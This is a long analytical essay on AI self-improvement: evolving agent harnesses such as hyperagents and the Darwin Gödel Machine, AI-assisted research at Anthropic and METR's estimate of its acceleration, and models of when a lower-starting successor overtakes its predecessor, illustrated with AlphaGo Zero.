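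A more revealing experiment moved evolved hyperagents to a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. Each improver had 50 rounds to produce a better grader and could not change itself. The original improver made no progress. An evolved improver reached 62% accuracy starting from the original task-performing part, while the original improver reached only 10% starting from an evolved task-performing part. The hyperagents therefore carried over mostly their skill at improving. The evolved improvers had given themselves records of past scores and a memory of what had worked, both useful in any field.

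This is good evidence that a system can get better at improving itself, but the evidence that such gains compound is much weaker. When evolved hyperagents continued for 200 rounds on the grading task, with the improver free to change, they reached 64%. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The evolved hyperagents had already reached 63% in the 50-round experiment, so four times as many rounds and a self-modifying improver added only about one percentage point. Their earlier experience seems to have given them a head start but little lasting advantage.

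Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that gains get harder as scores rise, so small gains can still matter. They also say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) found a similar slowdown on a task that involved speeding up low-level code. Hyperagents and another method tended to level off when their current way of searching stopped producing useful candidates. The paper's own method has an agent revise the search procedure when this happens. The best program it found took 1,138 processor cycles after 100 rounds and 1,121 after 200, so the second 100 rounds brought a 1.5% improvement.

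### Gains that come with losses

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of harness evolution under the same conditions, with GPT-5.4 as the frozen model. Agents could rewrite the source code of one harness, MiniSWE, but in the other, OpenAI's coding harness Codex, they could change only outer layers such as prompts and skills. The tests were 97 banking tasks and 89 command-line tasks, and the final agents attempted each task eight times.

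The table gives the change in average success rate, in percentage points, with the round that produced the winning version in brackets.

| Method | Banking, MiniSWE | Banking, Codex | Command line, MiniSWE | Command line, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 27.4% | 30.3% | 65.9% | 69.9% |
| AHE | +5.4 (2) | +5.9 (15) | +4.4 (18) | +2.1 (20) |
| HyperAgents | +5.2 (9) | +6.6 (18) | +1.8 (17) | +2.7 (18) |
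| A-Evolve | −1.2 (1) | −2.2 (1) | +2.1 (4) | −2.0 (2) |
| GEPA | +0.8 (11) | −0.8 (5) | +2.7 (20) | −1.8 (15) |

Eleven of the sixteen agents improved, but none by more than 6.6 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench, though the tests differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. The most likely reason for the gap is that the Darwin Gödel Machine started with a weaker model and a very crude file editor, which left many easy things to fix. Eight of the eleven improved agents cost more per attempt than the agents they started from.

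All sixteen agents solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved in eight attempts, and failed every attempt at some that it had solved. One gained 5.2 points on average but failed every attempt at ten tasks the original had solved. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because an agent that solves a task once in eight attempts could easily fail the next eight without having changed. But the researchers also found real differences in behaviour, such as agents stopping too early or writing programs that worked only on their own machine.

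One remedy is to reject any edit that breaks something. *DarwinX* (2026) accepts an edit only if it solves something new without losing earlier successes, but it also stores the variants it rejects, because an edit in one of them may become useful when combined with another. Wang and colleagues' results support keeping them. They found that stricter acceptance rules sometimes discarded useful alternatives, and that the highest-scoring agent did not produce the best offspring on average in any of the four groups they examined. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore judges agents by how promising their descendants are.

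### Does self-improvement require self-knowledge?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang offer a more fundamental explanation of why these loops stall. They start from an observation the mathematician John von Neumann made in the 1940s: machines usually build things simpler than themselves, while living things can have offspring that are at least as complex as they are. He suggested that below a critical level of complexity, each generation is simpler than the last, but above it this need not happen. He designed a self-reproducing machine that carries its own blueprint. It follows the blueprint to build its offspring, then copies the blueprint and passes it on.

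They argue that self-improvement has a similar threshold. To improve without outside help, a system needs a description of itself that it can run, evaluate and change. Suppose *f* simulates a program for a limited number of steps, *V* evaluates the result and *M* modifies the program accordingly. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that, if all three are computable, there is a program *ω* such that

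*ω* ≃ *M*(*V*(*f*(*ω*)))

The symbol ≃ means the two programs behave identically, so *ω* behaves like the version of itself that results from simulating, evaluating and modifying it. A program can therefore refer to its own code without an infinite regress. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call a program's ability to simulate itself "introspection" and conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with an architecture of this kind.

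They find no evidence that today's language models have it. A model has far more weights than it can read at one time, and its statements about itself may simply imitate what people write about AI. The experiments they review had mixed results on whether models have any special access to their own workings. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour. Another, with 21 models, found no such advantage.

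The argument has limited application to real AI, because the theorem behind it concerns self-contained programs that can rewrite themselves completely, while a real system can use tests, tools and other programs outside itself. Ordinary training has improved models enormously without any self-knowledge, because the optimiser only has to find small changes that reduce the error. Developers have also made better models for years while understanding little about how the weights produce behaviour. Testing can apparently substitute for self-knowledge, though it takes many failed attempts.

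Even with perfect self-knowledge, a system could not always determine which changes are improvements. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge that Rice's theorem still applies to a system that can read all of its own code, and that their conjecture doesn't guarantee that performance will rise. A weaker, more plausible claim is that a system with a better model of itself would waste fewer attempts. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang leave open whether the threshold is sharp or the benefits of introspection grow gradually.

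### Why harness loops level off

A simpler explanation covers most of the evidence. A harness removes obstacles between a model and its task, and the number of obstacles is limited. For example, a model might solve 20 of 100 tasks, fail 40 because its tools are clumsy or its answers are in the wrong format, and fail the other 40 because it can't work out the solution. Removing every obstacle would let it solve 60, and the easiest obstacles go first. This explanation also fits *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), in which a frozen DeepSeek model rewrote its own harness for a set of games and improved consistently on those of moderate difficulty.

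In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the model and the harness limited each other. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent, which had a crude harness, still scored 19% on SWE-bench, while the best evolved agent rose from 50% to 59.5%. The better model helped only after the harness had improved, when the model was again limiting performance.

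The frozen model also has to generate the improvements. A better harness can give it a memory and clearer records, as in *Hyperagents*, but its judgement about what to try next still comes from the same weights. So each gain in performance adds little to the speed of further improvement, which means the returns exponent is low.

Small gains are also hard to recognise. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the key to evolving agents with frozen models is identifying which changes are real improvements. In Wang and colleagues' data, an agent's success rate typically varied by two to five percentage points from one pass through the tasks to the next. With a variation of 3.5 points, an agent that is truly 2 points better than its parent will score lower about a third of the time if each gets a single pass. More testing helps, but detecting a gain half as large with the same reliability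 takes about four times as many tests.

A harness can raise the ceiling somewhat by using more compute per task, adding tools or storing knowledge that the model lacks. An agent could also, in principle, write a program that trains a better model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest this as a next step for the Darwin Gödel Machine but did not attempt it because training is expensive. Such an agent would no longer be limited by its frozen model, but each round of self-improvement would take as long as a training run.

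## Systems that help build the next model

AI companies already use their current models to help train new ones. The companies hold most of the evidence about how much this helps.

### What a model contributes to its successor

AI models contribute most visibly by writing code. A training run needs software that feeds in data, spreads the work over thousands of chips and recovers when some of them fail. Reinforcement learning also needs simulated workplaces where the new model can practise. A model that writes this software saves its developers time, which helps the next model only if they use it well.

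Developers also test changes on small models before they risk a large training run. The current model can write the code for these tests, run them, watch for faults and summarise the results. It may also suggest changes to test, though a person might still choose which ones get the compute.

Training data and grades affect the successor more directly. A model can write practice problems and solutions and throw out those that fail a check. It can also score answers against a written rubric when no automatic test exists. In both cases the model's judgements, including the mistaken ones, shape the successor's weights. If a grader scores confident answers above correct ones, the successor learns to sound confident.

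Training efficiency is the easiest contribution to measure, because a faster calculation can be checked for correct results. *AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program. The system runs and scores each version automatically, then builds on the best ones. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1% and made Gemini's successors slightly cheaper to train.

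A 1% saving on a three-month training run is less than a day. Developers would need about 70 such savings, each taking 1% off the remaining time, to halve the run. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Both savings are useful to a company of Google's size, but they came from problems where solutions could be scored automatically, and neither made a model better at finding the next saving.

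A 2026 experiment called A-Evolve-Training automated work on training a model with 30 billion weights. Its four rounds brought modest gains. Harness loops often improve quickly at first and then level off, so four rounds are too few to show whether gains from automated training would continue for longer than that.

### From more code to faster research

Inside Anthropic, the amount of code has grown much faster than these savings. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer. The company said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

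In a note on these figures, METR (2026) worked out what they might mean for a researcher's total output. One of its models is the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

research output = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1−*β*)

*C* is the amount of code, *N* is all the researcher's other work, and *β* is the share of time that went to coding before AI. If *β* is a half and code rises eightfold while *N* stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. In all of METR's models, the gain is more than twofold, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If eight times as many lines contain only four times as much useful code, output in this example only doubles.

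A company's progress also depends on experiments, so it speeds up less than its researchers do. In the earlier example of a research formula, labour had an exponent of 0.6 and experiments 0.4. If researchers became 2.8 times as productive and experiments stayed fixed, progress would be about 1.9 times as fast. The exponent is only an illustration, but the calculation shows how eight times as much code could mean less than twice the progress.

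Anthropic's second measure is the share of its research and development that Claude "leads". This rose from under 1% in February to a reported 26% in August 2026. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a bias in how they judge AI work could affect the result. The increase is hard to doubt, but the exact figure is less reliable.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated this series. Todd projects that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and that the work could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. But the series covers only six months, and tasks differ in difficulty. If AI takes over the easiest work first, the last quarter of the research could take much longer to automate than the first.

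OpenAI makes a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company says that, by its own measurements, it has reached its goal of building a "research intern", which it defines as AI that can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people still had to step in on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI's target date for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment is March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

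### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and none directly measures how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is more independent and comes closer to measuring that speed directly. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October.

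METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff numbers. It also saw records of how much code Anthropic produced and how much it spent on running AI agents. About fifteen staff members gave interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

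The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Based on all the evidence they saw, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed among themselves and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

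| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The second row is a better guide to the uncertainty than the confidence interval in the first. The interval accounts only for noise under one method of analysing the data, and other reasonable methods exist, some of which yield almost no acceleration.

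The 1.4 in the third row is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later speed-up look too large, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first explanation is right, the true acceleration at Anthropic is probably well below 1.9.

Still, doubling the rate of gain on an index like this would be a bigger change than it sounds. If Naam's rule of five points per doubling of the time horizon held here, the horizon would grow sixteenfold each year at 20 points a year, compared with fourfold at 10.

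### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Growing training runs could have improved Anthropic's models in both periods, but the growth of those runs did not speed up enough to explain the faster progress.

METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

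Taken literally, the 80% implies a progress multiplier below 1.9. The pace rose to 1.9 times its old value. If AI supplied four-fifths of the increase, progress without the additional AI help would have run at about 1.2 times the old pace, and the AI help sped that up by a factor of about 1.6. The full multiplier could be slightly higher, because the old pace already included a little help from AI.

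Another possible cause is a change in the models themselves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models arrived in late 2024, so METR's earlier period already includes more than a year of them. Their arrival alone cannot explain a further acceleration after October 2025, but the training methods behind them may have continued to produce gains.

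Staff surveys are weak evidence of how much AI raises a company's productivity. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model reported being, on average, around 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual gains are not the same as company-wide gains.

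METR (2026) also found in its own survey of AI users that respondents struggled to answer complex questions about quantities accurately. In the illustrative research formula, a true twelvefold gain in labour would speed up progress by a factor of 4.4, well beyond anything METR measured. Either the employees overestimated their gains or other parts of the work held progress back, and quite possibly both.

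### What the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which their agreement allowed. Some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide. METR says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. His concern is reasonable and, like METR's complaint, reflects the problem that the evidence that would best explain the speed-up is also the most useful to competitors. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's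 conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

The report also has limits that more openness would not remove. AECI covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. An AI could improve twice as fast on those while improving much more slowly at messy work, such as deciding whether a surprising result deserves another month of work. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani include this among METR's own reasons why its figure might be too high. But METR also says that growth on the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

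Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people rather than by making contributions on its own, although there were signs that independent contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training without people.

### Where the sceptics have evidence

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

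Two cases cannot support a general rule, and Anthropic's internal models may be better at this. But the result fits the rest of the evidence well. Agents that can do a project's engineering are enough to speed up a laboratory as long as someone competent checks the conclusions, but they would do much worse as its only researchers.

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) raises a different objection. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat while scores on public benchmarks were rising quickly. His reading concerns another company and predates METR's report, so it doesn't directly contradict that report. It does give good reason not to assume that Anthropic's doubling holds across the industry, and it adds to the doubt about whether gains on gradable tasks carry over to research.

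The view that AI has no noticeable effect on the pace of AI development is harder to defend now than it was early in 2026, when it was still respectable. Thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's central estimate is now well above Greenblatt's range, though the top of that range is just within what METR considers possible.

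Anthropic's published estimates also rose quickly. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, gave at least 1.5 times, and that for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 estimate because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Thezvi argues that these internal models rule out a single step up with Claude Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend, which is still a possible reading of the public data alone.

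In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

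### One doubling is not a series

Thezvi concludes from METR's report that full recursive self-improvement, with AI doing all of the work, may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. The report makes rapid automation more plausible, but automation would not necessarily make progress keep accelerating.

A company can double its pace once without the gain compounding. If coding was half the work and AI made it instantaneous, the company would stay at twice its old speed until AI improved at the rest of the work.

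Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two questions. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He breaks the feedback that an explosion would need into three stages, assuming a fixed amount of compute:

1. More capable AI supplies more research labour.
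2. More labour leads to more research effort in total, including experiments.
3. More effort leads to more capable AI.

The METR report changed Davidson's view most on the first stage, because moderate gains in capability had brought a large increase in useful labour. At the second stage, a speed-up of about two times from extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop progress almost at once. It does not rule out a shortage that begins to slow progress a little later, which Davidson had always found more plausible. It also does not show how much progress depends on algorithms that help only at larger scale.

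How we assess the third stage depends on what caused the acceleration. Davidson thinks part of it came from progress becoming temporarily easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, so that the same effort achieved more. The less of the acceleration we attribute to AI labour, the more we must attribute to this stage. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must therefore rate at least one part of the loop more highly.

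The loop can still fade if each gain leads to a smaller one, as in Burtsev's comparison with epidemics. For example, a 10% gain in capability might bring 20% more labour. But if experiments don't keep up, that might add only 12% to research effort and 8% to the next model's capability. One doubling of the company's pace isn't enough to show whether the loop is fading or growing, especially when the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

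The table shows three ways progress could continue from a pace of 2. Each row covers the amount of progress that took two years at the rate before October 2025, and the entries are the months needed to make it. For simplicity, the pace changes only between rows.

| Amount of progress | Pace stays at 2 | Pace rises by 1 each time | Pace doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
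| Second | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Third | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 12 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Total | 48 | 30.8 | 22.5 |

Only the last column describes a series of doublings, but the middle one also keeps speeding up. Over the first two rows they differ by just two months. With measurements as noisy as METR's, it could take until 2028 to tell them apart.

METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data over the next 12 months, so it considers an even faster pace a significant risk. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view, so outsiders can't judge how close any bottleneck might be.

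Newer public measurements don't settle the matter either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's evaluations of publicly available models. But the case for a doubling at Anthropic relies on models that the public cannot test. The paper's full title also says that AI R&D-relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

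The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, August–September and September–October. These dates are only weak evidence of how long each generation takes, because training runs can overlap and a company may train several models side by side from the same ideas. If each model had helped to build the next, a round of development would now take one or two months. To count them as successive rounds, one would need to know how much Model 3 contributed to Model 4, and how much of that work Model 2 could have done just as well.

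## Successors that start lower and overtake

A company that trains its next model much as it trained the last one expects the new model to be better as soon as training ends. An AI that designs its own successor could instead build one that knows very little at first but learns faster.

Turing (1950) proposed something similar as a shortcut to a machine that could pass for an adult in conversation. He thought such a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write roughly a thousand digits of program a day, so at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to fill it, even if they discarded nothing. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped this would make it easy to program.

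Turing didn't expect to get the child machine right the first time. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this to evolution, with the machine's structure as its heredity, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected this process to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that fixes it.

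If a capable AI takes over as the experimenter, it could use Turing's proposal to build another system. But Turing's child machine only had to reach the level of an ordinary adult. He also assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child, so it didn't have to learn unusually fast.

### Lower start, faster gain, higher ceiling

To overtake its predecessor, a successor that starts lower must improve faster and have a high enough ceiling, the level where further learning stops bringing gains. Because the predecessor may keep improving, the ceiling must be above the level the predecessor will have reached when the successor catches up, not just above its level when the successor starts.

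A half-trained copy of the predecessor also starts lower and improves quickly, but it is following the predecessor's own learning curve and, with the same training, will end up at about the same level. A smaller model of the same design may improve quickly too, because each step of its training takes less computation, but it levels off lower. A half-trained copy, a small model and a faster learner could all get the same score on a given day, and only their later progress would distinguish them.

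Extra chips can also speed up training, so a fair test of learning compares the two systems after the same amount of compute or the same number of examples.

A successor overtakes an earlier system on the same day on every scale that ranks systems in the same order. Most claims about growth depend more on the choice of scale. For example, which system is improving faster can differ from one of these scales to another.

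### Working out the crossing

Suppose the predecessor is at level 2 and gains 0.05 a month, while the successor starts at 0.5 and levels off towards 4. With *t* in months, their levels are

predecessor: *P*(*t*) = 2 + 0.05*t*

successor: *S*(*t*) = 4 − 3.5*e*^(−*t*/6)

The successor's monthly rate of gain is one-sixth of its remaining distance to the ceiling, so it learns fastest at the start, at almost 0.6 a month. After two months it is at about 1.5, still behind the predecessor's 2.1. Both are at 2.2 by about month four. The successor passes level 3 at seven and a half months, while the predecessor would need 20 months to get there.

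From about month 15 the predecessor again improves faster than the successor, and it catches up at month 40. This is partly an artefact of the straight line, since no real system improves at a constant rate forever.

The table shows the effect of changing the ceiling or the speed of learning while the predecessor and the successor's starting level stay the same. The learning time is the 6 in the formula, so a larger number means slower learning.

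| Ceiling | Learning time (months) | Successor overtakes (month) | Predecessor catches up (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.0 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.8 | 40 |
| 4 | 12 | 10.3 | 37 |
| 4 | 18 | never | – |
| 6 | 6 | 2.1 | 80 |
| 3 | 6 | 9.2 | 17 |
| 2.5 | 6 | never | – |

Doubling the learning time from 6 to 12 months more than doubles the wait before the successor overtakes, because the predecessor keeps improving. With a learning time of 18 months, the successor never catches up. It initially gains almost four times as fast as the predecessor, and its ceiling is twice the predecessor's starting level, but its progress slows too early. It comes closest around month 24, at 3.1 against the predecessor's 3.2, and then falls further behind.

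A ceiling of 2.5 fails for a different reason. It is above the predecessor's level on the first day, but the predecessor reaches 2.5 at month ten, when the successor is only at 2.1.

Improving the predecessor can also keep a successor from overtaking it. If better tools and notes let the predecessor gain 0.2 a month instead of 0.05, the successor in the first row would never catch up.

### AlphaGo Zero

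The clearest precedent is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, from 2017. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Lee, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, so its first moves were random, and it was not trained on any human games.

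AlphaGo Zero improved by repeatedly searching for moves and training on the results, a method AlphaZero later used. A new version of its neural network replaced the best version so far in the practice games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same architecture trained on human games. The human-trained network was stronger at first. Three hours into its training, AlphaGo Zero was still greedily capturing stones like a beginner. It beat the human-trained network within the first 24 hours. After 36 hours it surpassed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while its opponent used 48.

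The human-trained network remained better at predicting human experts' moves. By that measure of skill, AlphaGo Zero never overtook it, even while winning the games.

AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee came partly from a better architecture, not only from learning without human games. When Silver and colleagues tested the architecture separately, two changes to it each added around 600 Elo points. Comparing AlphaGo Zero with the human-trained network better isolates the effect of the training method, because both used the new architecture. But the human-trained network only imitated people, so the comparison doesn't show what imitation followed by self-play could have achieved.

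AlphaGo Zero learned quickly in calendar time, but it needed an enormous amount of practice to overtake its predecessor. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasted 200 moves on average, that adds up to about twelve years of thinking time. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. AlphaGo Zero is therefore not a case of learning from few examples.

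AlphaGo Lee did not design the program that replaced it. The researcher Anders Sandberg told AFP in 2017 that the clever insights behind the improvement came from humans, and that he would start to worry when software began suggesting such insights.

Go is also an unusually easy case. The program had the exact rules, so it could simulate any sequence of moves without error. It could play as many practice games as its computers allowed. Each game ended within 722 moves, and a fixed scoring rule determined the winner. The Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* points out that Go is a game of perfect information, without the messiness of most real-world problems. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess with AlphaZero, which had the same advantages there.

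A system learning to do AI research couldn't simulate a training run exactly without carrying it out. Practice would use up scarce compute, and it would often be unclear whether an idea had succeeded. Researchers now working on faster learners have to cope with all three problems.

### Why accept a lower start?

A designer has little reason to start again while the existing system is improving quickly, but more reason as progress slows. Genewein and colleagues expect radically new designs to appear mainly when improvements to the current approach reach a ceiling.

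In the crossing model, a system's design sets its ceiling, which is how capable it could become with ideal data and enough compute. The design also sets the learning time, through how efficiently the system turns data and compute into capability. The data the system has accumulated helps determine its current level. A designer who wants a higher ceiling may therefore have to give up some of what the old system has learned.

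Old knowledge can also hold a learner back. Silver and colleagues suggest that training on human decisions may limit how good a system can become. In DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) give a more practical reason for doing without human knowledge, which may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

A company that replaces a system with a successor that starts lower loses work while the successor is behind. Suppose a company in the original example switched to the successor on the first day, and each system's monthly output equaled its level. The successor would be ahead from month four, but its total output would not catch up with what the predecessor would have produced until after month nine. The company can avoid most of this loss by keeping the predecessor in service until the successor overtakes it. Its main expense is then the compute used to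 train the successor.

Sunehag's general rule for such decisions is that a replacement is worthwhile once it saves more work on later tasks than it takes to build, switch to and maintain. If building and switching take 100 units of work, and the replacement saves 12 units a month but needs 2 for upkeep, it breaks even after ten months. A designer that only counts savings over the next six months would reject it, however good it eventually became. Self-improving software can plan further ahead. For example, the improver that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built for their hyperagents has access to all earlier agents and their results, and it can propose changes meant to bring benefits many generations later.

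### Knowing in advance that the curves will cross

Early results are a poor guide to where a learning curve will end. The successor in the original example scores 0.5 at the start and about 1.5 at month two. Another successor, with a ceiling of only 2, would have the same two scores if its learning time were about 1.8 months. At month one, the first would score 1.04 and the second 1.13, so a measurement error of 0.09 could hide the difference between a system that approaches level 4 and one that never catches its predecessor. Their scores at month four, 2.2 and 1.8, would be much easier to tell apart, but by then the first successor has already caught up with its predecessor.

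Tests of individual skills can mislead as well. Human beginners in Go learn early on about the ladder, a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in its training. A tester who used ladders to check whether the program had learned the basics might well have given up on it too soon.

Past trends offer some help. Genewein and colleagues note that performance has often risen predictably with compute over a limited range, although simple formulas sometimes break down. They consider the effects of truly new designs nearly impossible to predict. But the designer may need such a design to raise the ceiling.

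Self-editing coding agents provide some direct evidence. In their work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang, Hu and colleagues assumed that a better coding agent would also be better at improving itself, since changing its own software is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026, first posted in October 2025). After a search had finished, for each agent it had produced, they found the best score among its descendants and checked how well the agent's own performance would have predicted that score.

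An agent's own performance was a poor guide to how good its best descendant became. For two earlier methods that rely on that performance, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Even at 0.44, an agent's performance accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores an agent by the combined results of the agent and its descendants. Suppose each agent takes 10 tests. Agent A passes 5 and its two offspring pass 4 and 3, while agent B passes only 3 but its offspring pass 6 and 7. A and its offspring have passed 12 of 30 tests, and B and its offspring have passed 16, so the search is more likely to build on B. This kind of estimate correlated with the best descendant's score at between 0.51 and 0.87.

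On 60 software tasks, the method raised the success rate from 40% to 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% under the same conditions, a difference of only two tasks. The reduction in computer time is more impressive, since the method needed less than half as many processor hours.

A family estimate still requires the designer to build and test some offspring, much as Turing planned to try one child machine after another. These agents also changed only their harnesses, while the underlying models stayed frozen. The experiment shows that a weak agent can have strong descendants, which is related to, but different from, a weak network learning to outperform a strong one.

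### Passing on the predecessor's knowledge

If a predecessor could give its successor everything it knew, the successor would be an ordinary improved model, at least as good as the old one from the first day. How much of that knowledge a designer can transfer depends on where it is stored.

Knowledge in notes, software and written proofs is the easiest to pass on, because the successor can look it up. Sunehag analyses a replacement that must keep giving the same answers as the old system. If the replacement can still access the old store of answers, a small adapter may be enough. If it has to store the answers itself and they can't be compressed, the work of transferring them grows at least in proportion to their number.

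Knowledge in the weights is harder to move. Copying weights generally requires the two networks to have matching structures, which a new design may not allow. The successor can instead train on the predecessor's outputs. Sunehag cites a network trained on the values that a chess engine's search had assigned to moves. The network can play strongly without searching, so it learned in training much of what the engine had to compute by searching.

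The way the teacher communicates also limits how much the pupil can learn from the teacher. Turing pointed out that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys very little information with each signal, so he also wanted the child machine to understand instructions in some language. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the pupil, which makes the pupil harder to test.

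Suppose inherited knowledge lets the successor in the crossing model start at 1.5 instead of 0.5, with the same ceiling of 4 and learning time of 6 months. It then overtakes the predecessor after 1.6 months instead of 4 months. After a year, however, it is at 3.7, only slightly above the 3.5 it would have reached without inheritance.

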